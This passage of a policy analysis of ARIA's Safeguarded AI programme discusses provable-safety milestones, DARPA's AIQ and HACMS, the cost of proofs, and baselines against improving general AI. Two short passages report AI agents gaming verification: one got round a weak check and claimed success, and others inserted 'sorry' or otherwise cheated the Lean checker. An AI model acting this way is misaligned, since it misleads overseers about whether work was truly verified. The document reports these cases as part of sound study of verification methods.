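None of this explains why the same organisation had to approve the requirements and maintain the code. The backend and interface software was to be open source, so maintaining it did not require secrecy. Programme staff could have approved the first requirements after consulting available machine-learning experts, and one of the backend teams could have maintained software it had helped write. The machine-learning organisation would still have had to specify what its training systems needed, but a delay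 in choosing it would have held up only that part of the backend. The cancellation of the machine-learning work in late 2025 left both duties without their planned owner.

### Working in sequence or in parallel

ARIA could have avoided many of these dependencies by finishing each part before starting the next. This approach risks less money, because the funder never pays programmers to implement a theory that turns out to be useless. With the durations ARIA planned, however, the programme would have ended in February 2031, more than three years after it was due to close. The theory was due in September 2026, and a year of programming, two years of machine learning and 17 months of applications work would have followed.

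Working in parallel saves that time but causes some rework when an early guess proves wrong. There is least rework where a team can start with a rough version of what it needs and easily replace it later. Handwritten models served as the rough version in applications. For the backend, ARIA asked for software that could check proofs in several existing formats, including Lean 4's, a widely used tool for writing computer-checkable mathematical proofs. Programmers could start with those formats before the new languages were ready.

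Machine learning researchers could have used the same shortcut by testing a verified controller on one of the handwritten application models. If ARIA had kept to the thesis's order and funded machine learning third, it might have had some results of this kind when it had to decide on the £18m award. Although narrow, they would have been better evidence for judging the sceptics' claim than a 50-page plan.

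One large advantage of the late start was that much of the budget was still uncommitted. At the beginning of December 2025, ARIA's published plans still included unawarded funding of £18m for machine learning, at least £8.2m for applications and £1m for sociotechnical work. Together these came to about £27m, nearly half of the programme's £59m. ARIA could therefore move the £18m to tooling without having to close a new organisation.

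A funder has reason to start early on work that other teams depend on, and to delay large commitments to work that general AI may soon be able to do. These aims conflicted for machine learning in Safeguarded AI, which was both kinds of work. ARIA could have eased the conflict by funding a small experimental team early, giving the approval and maintenance duties to somebody else, and holding back the £18m. The early team would have needed some of the security planned for the full organisation, but experiments on small models with existing tools would have carried much less risk of misuse than the complete system.

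### DARPA's phases for a related problem

Another way to divide such a programme is by the difficulty of the problem, so that every kind of team works in every phase. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) invites proposals for a programme, AIQ, that tests whether mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. At present, an evaluator can run a model on a thousand questions and still have no rigorous basis for predicting how it will do on the next thousand. AIQ's researchers are supposed to provide that basis.

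DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each. The first covers specific problems, such as predicting a model's result on one test from its results on similar tests, and whole classes of problems. DARPA's target for specific problems is a prediction within 5% of the measured result. The second phase covers combinations of classes and the design of the models themselves. For the design work, researchers should be able to predict, for example, which of two models will be better at logical reasoning.

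Theory teams and testing teams work at the same time in both phases. The theory teams derive results and try them on their own data, and the testing teams then check them at a larger scale on openly available models such as Llama. DARPA barred any organisation from doing both jobs so that none would judge its own theory in the main evaluation. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware reports a $3.7m contract to lead the testing.

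Each phase of AIQ ends with an evaluation and demonstrations. The review after 18 months therefore examines theory and testing together, on a smaller version of the final question. In Safeguarded AI, the reviews planned for mid-2026 would have examined requirements documents and application areas separately. AIQ is also less vulnerable to the failure of one theory team, since the others can carry on. It depends more on its testing teams, because the theory teams have to fit their software to the testers' interfaces. DARPA describes the evaluation as an opportunity to measure progress, which leaves open what it would do if the predictions missed the target.

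AIQ had an easier job in one respect, because its teams can test a theory on models that anyone can download, while ARIA's teams needed a new language, new software and a customer before they could attempt the full demonstration. ARIA therefore could not simply have copied DARPA's calendar, but it had a way to divide its own work by difficulty. Its application teams were already producing curricula of test problems, and the thesis had suggested five sizes of problem for each area, from almost trivial to one whose solution would transform the field.

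ARIA could have scheduled a joint milestone for each size. By mid-2026, for instance, one team from each strand might have had to take an easy grid problem from a handwritten model to a checked certificate, using existing tools where the new ones were missing. This would have taken time away from the main work, and success on an easy problem is weak evidence of success on a hard one. But the teams would have learned whether the parts fitted together more than a year before the schedule required them to test this.

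## Choosing measures of interim progress

An interim measure is useful only if its result depends on whether the final goal is attainable. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that proofs of safety will ever extend to powerful AI systems. The funder picks a test that teams would fail 70% of the time if the goal is out of reach and 10% if it is attainable. By Bayes' rule, a failure should cut the funder's confidence to about 3%, and a pass should raise it to 43%. If the failure rates were 60% and 50% instead, a failure would lower confidence only to 17%.

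Nobody knows such percentages precisely, but rough guesses are enough to reject measures that would look much the same whether or not the idea will work. Many measures have this problem, because a team can publish papers, release software and hold workshops for years while pursuing an idea that will never work.

### Theory and software

Dalrymple planned to judge theory mainly by reuse, meaning how far participants built on one another's results. This makes sense when 22 projects are supposed to produce one language, because an isolated theorem would add little. But the participants shared a funder, were to meet every quarter, and knew how their work would be judged. They could build on one another's definitions for years without finding out whether a computer can check a proof in the language in a reasonable time. Reuse by the backend programmers would be better evidence, because they would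 have to reject any mathematics that ran too slowly.

The thesis also listed open problems, and answers to those would be more informative than reuse. One problem concerned uncertainty. Engineers can estimate the probability that a power station will fail tomorrow, but for some events they have no basis for a probability and can only list what might happen. A world model needs to handle both. In the known ways of combining them, the result could depend on the order in which a modeller wrote down independent steps. Participants at the programme's first workshop asked whether this defect could be removed, and whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could be combined into a proof for the whole. A theorem showing that proofs can't be combined in this way for most realistic systems would be a serious setback for the programme. Expert reviewers are still necessary, because a team can answer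 an easier version of a question and present it as the original.

Dalrymple proposed judging the software's backend by whether it met its requirements, and the interfaces by reviews from users across the programme. Both measures are easy to satisfy, because the backend teams helped write their own requirements and users may like an interface that makes it pleasant to approve a faulty specification.

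Ammann's 2026 thesis describes features that a funder could test more rigorously. For example, the software should check changes incrementally, so that adding one fact does not require rechecking everything. Programmers could make the same small change to a model with 1,000 components and to one with 100,000, and compare how long the checks take. If checking time grows with the size of the whole model, large fleets of AI agents will spend most of their time waiting.

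Ammann also expects people to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. To test an interface for this work, a funder could plant 20 errors in a grid specification and count how many the engineers find with and without the interface. If engineers kept missing most of the errors with every interface tried, that would cast serious doubt on the whole approach, because even a correct proof doesn't show that a system is safe if the specification is wrong.

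### The ladder of problem sizes

Applications allow a more direct measure, because Dalrymple wanted each area to offer similar problems at five sizes, labelled n1 to n5. The thesis left the sizes to each area. For grid dispatch, the job of deciding from minute to minute which generators should run, they might be as follows:

| Size | Dalrymple's description | Possible grid problem |
|---|---|---|
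| n1 | Almost trivial | One generator supplying one town |
| n2 | Solvable on paper, but tricky | Two regions joined by one power line |
| n3 | Interesting in practice, but routine for existing methods | A 39-junction test network in normal operation |
| n4 | At the limit of what seems practical today | A national network with storage and sudden disconnections |
| n5 | A game-changer | The same network with millions of solar panels, batteries and cars |

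The n1 problem needs only the two inequalities from the example at the start. At n2, the power line adds a new way to fail. Suppose the line can carry 500 MW, and a region with 200 MW of backup power loses an 800 MW power station. The region then needs 600 MW from its neighbour, which would overload the line even if the neighbour has that much to spare. The certificate therefore has to show that each region's backup plus the line's capacity covers the largest possible loss.

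Success at n3 would show that proof can handle a problem operators already manage by simulation. A proof gives a stronger guarantee than simulation, but success at n3 is weak evidence about larger networks, because methods that work there can fail completely at n4. If each generator can be on or off, ten generators have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check one at a time, but a hundred have more than 10³⁰, which is too many to check individually. A team that succeeds at n4 must have found a way to treat many cases together or to prove the parts separately, and it would need the same ability at n5.

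How quickly effort grows with system size is more informative than the largest size a team has reached. Suppose two teams each verify three power networks, in 1, 4 and 16 minutes. The first team's networks have 10, 20 and 40 generators. Its time quadruples whenever the network doubles in size, so 1,280 generators would take about 11 days. The second team's networks have 10, 12 and 14 generators. Its time doubles with every generator added, so 40 generators would take about 2,000 years.

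Teams can also make a problem look harder than it is. A network of 5,000 identical junctions may be easier to verify than one of 500 irregular ones, so someone outside the verification team should choose the test cases. Even n5 is only a grid, so solving it would be valuable but would not show whether the method works for other kinds of systems.

### Scope and scale

Ammann's thesis covers that gap with two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify. It widens from software that runs in discrete steps to physical quantities that change continuously, from certain outcomes to probabilities and then to probabilities nobody knows exactly, and from single programs to several running at once. The hardest systems also include hardware, physical surroundings and neural networks. Scale is how close verified work gets to real use. It runs from toy examples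 and isolated lemmas, through components and subsystems, to whole systems that people maintain and that survive changes and attacks.

A programme can make progress on scale and scope separately without getting much closer to the final goal. The seL4 kernel is far along on scale, since people use it in real products, but it is ordinary software of a kind mathematicians know how to model. The barrier functions for grids have wider scope, because voltage and frequency change continuously, but researchers have demonstrated them only on test networks. A verified neural network running part of a real grid would need both scale and scope, so more verified kernels or toy controllers would not show that it was possible.

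This matters for Safeguarded AI because its applications work now starts with cybersecurity, where early success on scale is more likely. Ammann expects the programme's most measurable results to come from applications like these. A funder who wants evidence about the original goal should therefore record each project's position on both axes and check every year whether any single project has advanced on both. If verified software reaches millions of users by the end of 2027 while physical systems remain at the toy stage, the programme will have been useful, but the case for verified control of powerful AI will be little stronger.

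### Levels of guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The levels, slightly condensed, are:

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: AI generates causal models, and people test it against models they trust; 3: experts audit the causal models fully | 4: a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
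| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language interpreted by an opaque AI system | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties; 4: formal logic with neural networks standing for some concepts; 5: AI writes the parts and people audit them | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–2: ad hoc, then standard tests; 3–5: increasingly thorough automated tests | 6: sampling that would cover every case if it ran for ever; 7: the same, with a search for likely failures | 8: a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

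"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. The machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI aimed for levels 2 to 4 for world models and 6 to 9 for verification, so it could have met its verification target at level 6 or 7 without producing a strong guarantee.

Moving up a level is often poor evidence that the top is attainable, because the levels are ranked by safety, not difficulty. The certificate for one generator is at verifier level 10 because anyone can check its two inequalities by hand. A sampler that tries a billion cases a second could qualify for level 6, even though it would need about 40 trillion years to cover every on/off combination of 100 generators. Adding a search for likely failures would raise it to level 7 and might find real faults, but it would not bring a finite limit on the unchecked risk any closer.

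A higher level is stronger evidence of progress when everything else stays the same. If a team moves from level 7 to level 9 on the same n4 problem, with the same world model and specification, it has replaced an open-ended search with a bound, and other teams can try its method on something larger. If the problem also shrank, the team may only have found a case small enough for an old method. The weakest part limits the overall guarantee, so a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator tells us only about a simulator that nobody understands. Any claim of progress should therefore state the problem size and all three levels.

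### HACMS: testing proofs with attackers

The best-documented attempt to measure verified systems from outside is HACMS, the DARPA programme on secure vehicle software that Ammann cites as a precedent. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe how a red team of professional attackers examined every vehicle before the researchers changed it. The team had six weeks, the source code and all the documents, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. In one demonstration, the attackers sent a quadcopter in flight a command to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

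The programme then ran for three phases of 18 months, each ending with another attack. In the first phase the researchers gave the quadcopter a new chip and about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was free of a large class of memory errors, would discard any message without valid credentials, and would eventually deliver any valid message it received to the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

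The second phase added a much larger vehicle, Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, and a harder test. The main computer on each aircraft now ran seL4, which separated the critical software from an unverified section running Linux and a camera program. The researchers gave the red team full control of the unverified section. The attackers destroyed the quadcopter's camera software mid-flight, but they could not get out of their section or disturb the flight. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, the team later repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

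In the third phase the researchers tried to protect the helicopter against a dishonest maintenance worker and a camera that arrived with malicious software. They also began work on other systems, including ground robots and satellites. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they did this to show that the results were not limited to the first two aircraft. The evidence from these other systems is weaker, because some of the studies produced a proof of concept but others produced only a report on which tools might help.

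DARPA writes that the system has "yet to be successfully hacked". The red team's account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important attacks but reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the area its software was meant to keep it in, and the attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. In both cases the specification or model did not match what people wanted. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had left out of the programme early on, or arose when non-experts misunderstood what a tool guaranteed.

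The proofs had also assumed from the start that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. Fisher and colleagues give a similar warning about CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Random testing in 2011 found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The testers found none in the verified middle after about six years of processor time, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested.

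HACMS is a good model for an interim measure because people who had not written the software tested it. The red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles to set a baseline, and its later tests were harder. A funder could easily have recognised failure. But the test did not isolate the effect of proof, because the researchers also rewrote most of the quadcopter's code, added authentication and divided up the main computer, and there was no comparison vehicle with the same changes but no proofs. Nor did HACMS show that proofs scale. Much of its success came from needing fewer proofs, and Fisher and colleagues list "Don't verify all code" among their lessons. A small verified core can confine a camera program, but proving that an AI system running the grid will make safe decisions is a different problem.

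The sources also have a stake in the outcome. Kathleen Fisher created HACMS and became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, and Draper worked under contract for the programme. But Draper's job was to find faults, and the list of faults it published makes its praise more credible.

### The cost of proof

If proofs take too much work, nobody will use them for large systems, even where they are possible in principle. The usual example is seL4. Fisher and colleagues report that its designers wrote about 10,000 lines of C in two person-years, then spent 11 person-years on a correctness proof of about 480,000 lines and another nine improving their tools. For every 1,000 lines of code, the proof took 1.1 person-years, or 2 if the tools are included.

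Other authors count differently. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put seL4 at 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, which halves the ratio of proof to code. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) attributes all 22 of seL4's person-years to verification. It also gives six person-years for CompCert's proofs, while Fisher and colleagues give three for the compiler and proofs together. A funder who wants to know whether costs are falling has to set the counting rules first.

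Proof effort also depends on more than program size. In the projects that Fisher and colleagues list, the proof is between 9 and 100 times as long as the code, and the smallest program has the highest ratio. They suggest that seL4 took so much effort to verify because its correct behaviour takes a long specification and its parts depend heavily on one another. CompCert works in more than ten separate passes, and its developers could prove each one correct independently. Neural networks seldom have parts with separate specifications, which is a reason to expect that they will be difficult to verify.

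AI has recently made proofs far cheaper to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *SpecAgent* (2026) tests a system that writes specifications for C programs, and compares its cost with that of the manual work on a parser for security certificates. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) measures how well AI models prove properties of software written in Rust.

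| Work | Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 10,000 lines of C | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools |
| Certificate parser, by hand | Specifications and proofs for one program | 5 calendar months |
| xv6, with AI agents | One small kernel | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers |
| *SpecAgent* | One program, on average | $0.62 and 28 minutes |
| *VeruSAGE-Bench*, GPT-5 with a customised agent | One proof task | $0.52, with 56% of tasks proved |

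These figures do not convert into a common cost per line. The subscription cost for xv6 excludes the time of the researchers, who wrote 6,058 prompts while the agents ran for 2,153 hours. Half the prompts were no longer than 13 words, and the long ones mostly settled design questions, such as which abstraction an agent should use. The average of $0.52 for GPT-5 also understates the cost of a proof, because it works out at $0.93 per successful proof and the tasks it failed were probably harder. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 13 percentage points more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cost 2.4 times as much per task.

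Even so, the fall is large enough to weaken an old objection to provable safety, that nobody could afford the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further, arguing that verification now saves money because people cannot safely use code that AI writes so quickly unless a machine checks it. Its evidence is one project, in which a single person used a fleet of AI agents to take a network design from a theorem to a chip design in weeks. The argument is plausible for software, where the specification is often simpler than the code, but it does not apply to systems where writing the specification is the hard part.

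Faults in specifications matter more when proofs are cheap to produce. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a faulty key calculation passed every check because nobody had specified the relevant property. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success. Programmes should therefore track defects found after a proof is complete and hours spent on specifications, as well as the cost of the proofs.

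Lines of proof are no longer a very useful measure of progress, since AI can produce them by the hundred thousand. The cost of proofs may also fall for reasons unrelated to the programme. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), for example, found that a general coding agent did better than specialised proof systems. The most informative result would be a difference in cost between kinds of system. If proofs became cheap for ordinary software but stayed expensive for physical systems and neural networks, the obstacle would probably be something other than labour.

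### Community, capability and capital

ARIA's agency-wide measures of community, capability and capital flows are much less directly related to the technical question. On community, Pippy James told Grove that it was important to bring together people who might otherwise never have met. Capability covers new technologies that are starting to emerge. Capital includes new companies, and James counted 15 that ARIA had helped to create and nine others that had set up a UK headquarters after dealing with the agency.

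ARIA's 2025–26 annual report has more numbers of this kind. One organisation ARIA funds attracted over 5,000 people to 30 gatherings. Another supported 86 scientists and engineers, who started 26 companies and raised more than £7.5m. ARIA launched eight programmes against a target of seven and responded to 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days.

ARIA has 15 programmes in fields from neuroscience to climate, so it needs some figures that it can add up across them, and these may be good signs for the UK economy. But ARIA can raise attendance by paying for more events, and everyone who attends could believe in an approach that will fail. Several companies could also succeed in selling verified software even if nobody learned how to verify a neural network.

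Capital is the most informative of the three because investors risk their own money. Steven Chu told Grove that private funding often followed ARPA-E's within months, and that the $1.8bn the agency's projects attracted between 2009 and 2016 helped to protect its budget. But he also said that investors were not well equipped to evaluate technology and came partly because ARPA-E's experts had done so. If investors follow the agency's judgement, their money is not independent evidence that the judgement was right. Terence Kealey, a former university vice-chancellor who writes about research policy, raised another concern, that public grants may replace money companies would have spent anyway.

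For Safeguarded AI, ARIA could set more demanding measures under the same three headings. It could measure community by how many people outside the programme use its tools without being paid to, capability by the hardest problem solved at a stated level of guarantee, and capital by how many customers pay extra for a certificate. Low figures for community and capital would still be weak grounds for stopping, because good theory often has few users at first.

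### Ranking the measures

The ranking below is a judgement of how damaging each result would be to the original goal of guarantees for powerful AI, with the most damaging first. It assumes that at least two capable teams have made a fair attempt.

| Bad result | How far it should lower confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effort multiplies with every component added, whatever method the teams try | Very far | No realistic amount of computing would reach n5 |
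| Experts with the best available tools still miss serious errors in specifications | Very far | Proofs would guarantee the wrong thing |
| Verified systems keep failing through events that their world models omit, even after corrections | Far | The models may never be accurate enough |
| Verified work stays confined to ordinary software | Far | The goal requires physical systems and neural networks |
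| Guarantees stay below verifier level 8 on problems of n3 size or larger | Moderately | Weaker guarantees may still be useful, and new methods may appear |
| A verified controller performs much worse than an unverified one at n3 | Moderately | Few would adopt it, though better methods could narrow the gap |
| The theory projects do not combine into one language | Somewhat | Engineers could use several existing languages instead |
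| Proofs remain expensive | Somewhat | Better AI may reduce the cost later |
| Software misses its requirements or gets poor reviews | Slightly | Another team can rebuild it |
| Few people attend events, start companies or invest | Hardly at all | These depend mainly on publicity, fashion and the wider economy |

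## Measuring progress while general AI improves on its own

Even an informative measure can mislead a funder if general AI models are improving on it too. A team that doubles its score in two years may have had good ideas, or it may have switched to a newer model every few months. In the June 2025 call for its machine-learning organisation, ARIA told applicants to propose quantitative metrics for each of the strand's four technical objectives, with a baseline from off-the-shelf tools. It also asked how the metrics would change over two years through the team's work and through general AI progress, "assuming no slowdown".

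The questions were good, but an applicant could have answered the second with a single rising curve that combined the effects of the programme's work and general AI progress. The call also asked for a baseline only at the start. To find out what a programme has added, a funder needs a separate forecast for general AI and a new baseline at every review.

### Contribution and lead time

Let P(t) be the programme's score at time t, and let B(t) be the score that general models and existing tools reach on the same tasks at the same date. Then:

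apparent gain = P(t) − B(0)

contribution = P(t) − B(t)

Lead time is how much earlier a capability arrives because of the programme. It is the time L that general models need to catch up, given by B(t + L) = P(t).

Suppose general models solve 20% of a set of verification tasks when a programme begins. Two years later, the programme's system solves 60% and the latest general models solve 55%. The programme appears to have gained 40 points, but it contributed only 5, because general models gained the other 35 without it. At their average pace of about 1.5 points a month, general models will reach 60% in about three and a half months. If the work cost £18m, the funder paid roughly £5m for each month of lead time. That might be good value for software that protects hospitals from attacks already under way, but not for a tool that nobody will use before 2030.

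The answer changes if general AI stalls. If general models had stopped at 25%, the contribution would be 35 points and the lead time would last as long as the stall. If they had stopped at 55%, the contribution would still be 5 points, but the lead time could be years, so a funder needs both figures. If general models had reached 70%, the contribution would be −10 points, and the team should adopt the general model unless its own system is much cheaper or gives a stronger guarantee.

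### Repeating the comparison at each gate

The same programme might have held a review every six months, with the results below. Each forecast of lead time assumes that general models will keep improving at the pace of the previous six months.

| Month | Programme | General models | Contribution | Lead time forecast at the review | Actual lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 24% | 11 points | 16.5 months | 7.6 months |
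| 12 | 48% | 32% | 16 points | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 18 | 55% | 43% | 12 points | 6.5 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 2.5 months | Not yet known |

The programme's own score rises at every review, so a reviewer who saw only that score would keep funding it. But the programme's contribution peaks after a year and then falls, and by month 18 the reviewer can see the fall while there is still money to reallocate. Early forecasts of lead time were much too long, more than twice the true figure at month 6, because progress in general models was accelerating.

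To repeat the comparison properly, the funder has to fix the tasks and the scoring rule before work begins. At each review, someone outside the team runs the newest general models on those tasks, with any publicly available tools. The team should also try its own tools with the newest model, since its score may be low only because it built the tools around an older model.

### Giving the baseline a fair chance

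A team can make its contribution look large by testing general models badly. Some of the clearest examples come from Dafny, a language in which a programmer writes a specification beside the code and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets it. The solver often needs hints, and a test called DafnyBench removes the hints from 782 programs and measures how well an AI system can put them back.

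*AxDafny* (2026) presents a system that lets a general model revise its work after the checker rejects it. With GPT-5.5 at medium effort, the system verified 88.9% of the programs, while GPT-5.5 alone verified 54.6%. The 34-point difference overstates what the system adds, because GPT-5.5 alone had one attempt and the system had up to 15 rounds. A funder should instead compare the system with a general coding agent, which can also run a checker, read the errors and try again. In the same comparison, dafny-annotator, a specialised tool from 2024, scored 50.6%, so a general model now beats it on the first attempt.

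The baseline's budget matters as much as its number of attempts. The research organisation Epoch AI writes in *MirrorCode*, its account of a benchmark for large programming tasks, that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task. A single run of one MirrorCode task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. A programme that spends thousands of pounds on each proof should give the baseline the same budget per proof.

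When people and AI work together, a randomised comparison is best. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a small test on one task, but a funder could use the design to compare engineers who have a programme's toolkit with engineers who have only public tools. The result would be in hours saved, which are easier to value than benchmark points.

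### How fast the baseline has moved

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

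GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the suite had too few tasks that the best models could not do, even after METR (2026) had just enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

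The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on the period chosen. Cotra puts the rate from 2019 to 2025 at slightly under two doublings a year, which would multiply the horizon by up to 16 during a two-year award. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives one doubling every four months, which would multiply it by 64.

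MirrorCode is closer to building a whole system. The AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original and read the documentation. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's on every test, about a third of which the AI never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The task still counts as unsolved because the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

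### Benchmarks of verified code

Benchmarks of verified code give a more relevant baseline for Safeguarded AI than METR's tasks or MirrorCode, because neither of those requires a proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and had general models write both the code and the proof. The models normally had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages between them. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean.

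The paper also reports that success on existing Dafny verification tasks rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a lower figure, about 89%, for the best single model. By either figure, a team that started at 68% and reached 85% a year later would have fallen behind while appearing to make good progress.

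Harder benchmarks followed. *VeriContest* (2026) tests each step separately on competitive-programming problems in Verus. *SWE-Proof* (2026) attaches formal specifications and proofs to 500 real software issues. AxDafny was also tested on a new set of competition problems in Dafny.

| Test | What the AI had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, GPT-5.5 alone | Hints for existing code | 54.6% |
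| DafnyBench, *AxDafny* with GPT-5.5 | Hints for existing code | 88.9% |
| New Dafny problems, *AxDafny* | Verified programs for the hard problems | 28.0% |
| *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 | Code from a description in English | 97.5% |
| *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 | A formal specification | 57.2% |
| *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 | A proof | 13.8% |
| *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 | All of these for the same problem | 6.8% |

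GPT-5.5 alone could complete more than half the proofs in one test and fewer than one in seven in another, so the choice of tasks can matter more than a year of progress. The choice of language matters too. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications for classical algorithms in all three languages and found Dafny the easiest for AI models, because its solver automates more of the proof. A team could raise its score by moving from Lean to Dafny without getting better at verification.

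Scoring rules can also make progress look greater than it is. *Vero* (2026), which covers whole collections of verified code, counts only complete solutions. A partial score can rise because a model proves the easy properties, even though a property it leaves unproved may be false. The same rule would suit funders, since a controller that meets nine of its ten safety properties may still be unsafe.

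### What a famous proof does not settle

GPT-5.5's low score for proofs is already out of date as a guide to what AI can prove. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that under these equations a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speeds, even with no outside force. The proof has a version that a computer can check. Terence Tao (November 2026) discusses the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

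After this, a funder would have little reason to pay a specialised team just to show that AI can find difficult proofs. But the theorem also illustrates what a proof does not establish. The Navier–Stokes equations are a world model, and no real fluid reaches infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the model stops describing the fluid at small enough scales. The proof is correct about the equations, but checking it by computer does not show where they stop matching water or air.

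The statement to prove was also unusually clear, because mathematicians had spent decades agreeing on what would count as a solution. Nobody has done that for an AI controller on a national grid, where engineers would have to decide which failures to include and how much risk customers should bear. Even an AI system that could prove almost anything would not protect a grid if engineers planned for too small a power loss, as happened under Britain's security standard in August 2019.

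### Replaced work and complementary work

General AI makes some of a programme's work unnecessary and other work more valuable. Proof search belongs mainly to the first group. So does fine-tuning (training a general model further for a particular job), because the next general model may do the job without it. In ARIA's account of the 2025 change of course, Dalrymple said that many of the capabilities planned for the machine-learning team would probably arrive "by default", and cited METR's trend.

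Specifications and auditing become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce, for the reason Ammann gives for directing people's effort there. Small proof checkers that experts have examined thoroughly also become more valuable, because a stronger model that searches for longer is more likely to find a flaw in a checker. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen their results for "sorry", a word that makes Lean accept a gap where a proof should be, and for other ways of cheating that they saw models use.

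| Work | Likely effect of better general AI | Comparison that would show the programme's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Replaces it | The programme's prover against the newest general agent, with equal budgets |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly replaces it | The fine-tuned model against the next general model |
| Specifications | Makes them more valuable | Serious omissions that outside experts find, with and without the programme's tools |
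| Proof checkers | Makes them more valuable | Checking speed, and false proofs that attackers can get past each checker |
| Auditing | Makes it more valuable | Planted errors that engineers find, with and without the programme's tools |

A funder can test this division by trying the same tool with successive general models. Suppose a tool raises one model's score from 20% to 40%, and its successor's from 50% to 80%. The tool now adds 30 points instead of 20, so better models are making it more useful. If it raised the successor's score only from 50% to 55%, general AI would be replacing it. The tasks must be hard enough for this test to work, because no tool can add more than 5 points to a model that already scores 95%.

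The division may not last. *SWE-Proof*, which tested Claude Opus 4.8, identifies writing specifications as the main unsolved problem in verified programming, but general models are also improving at work that needs judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, a task that resembles writing specifications because the designer must decide what to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

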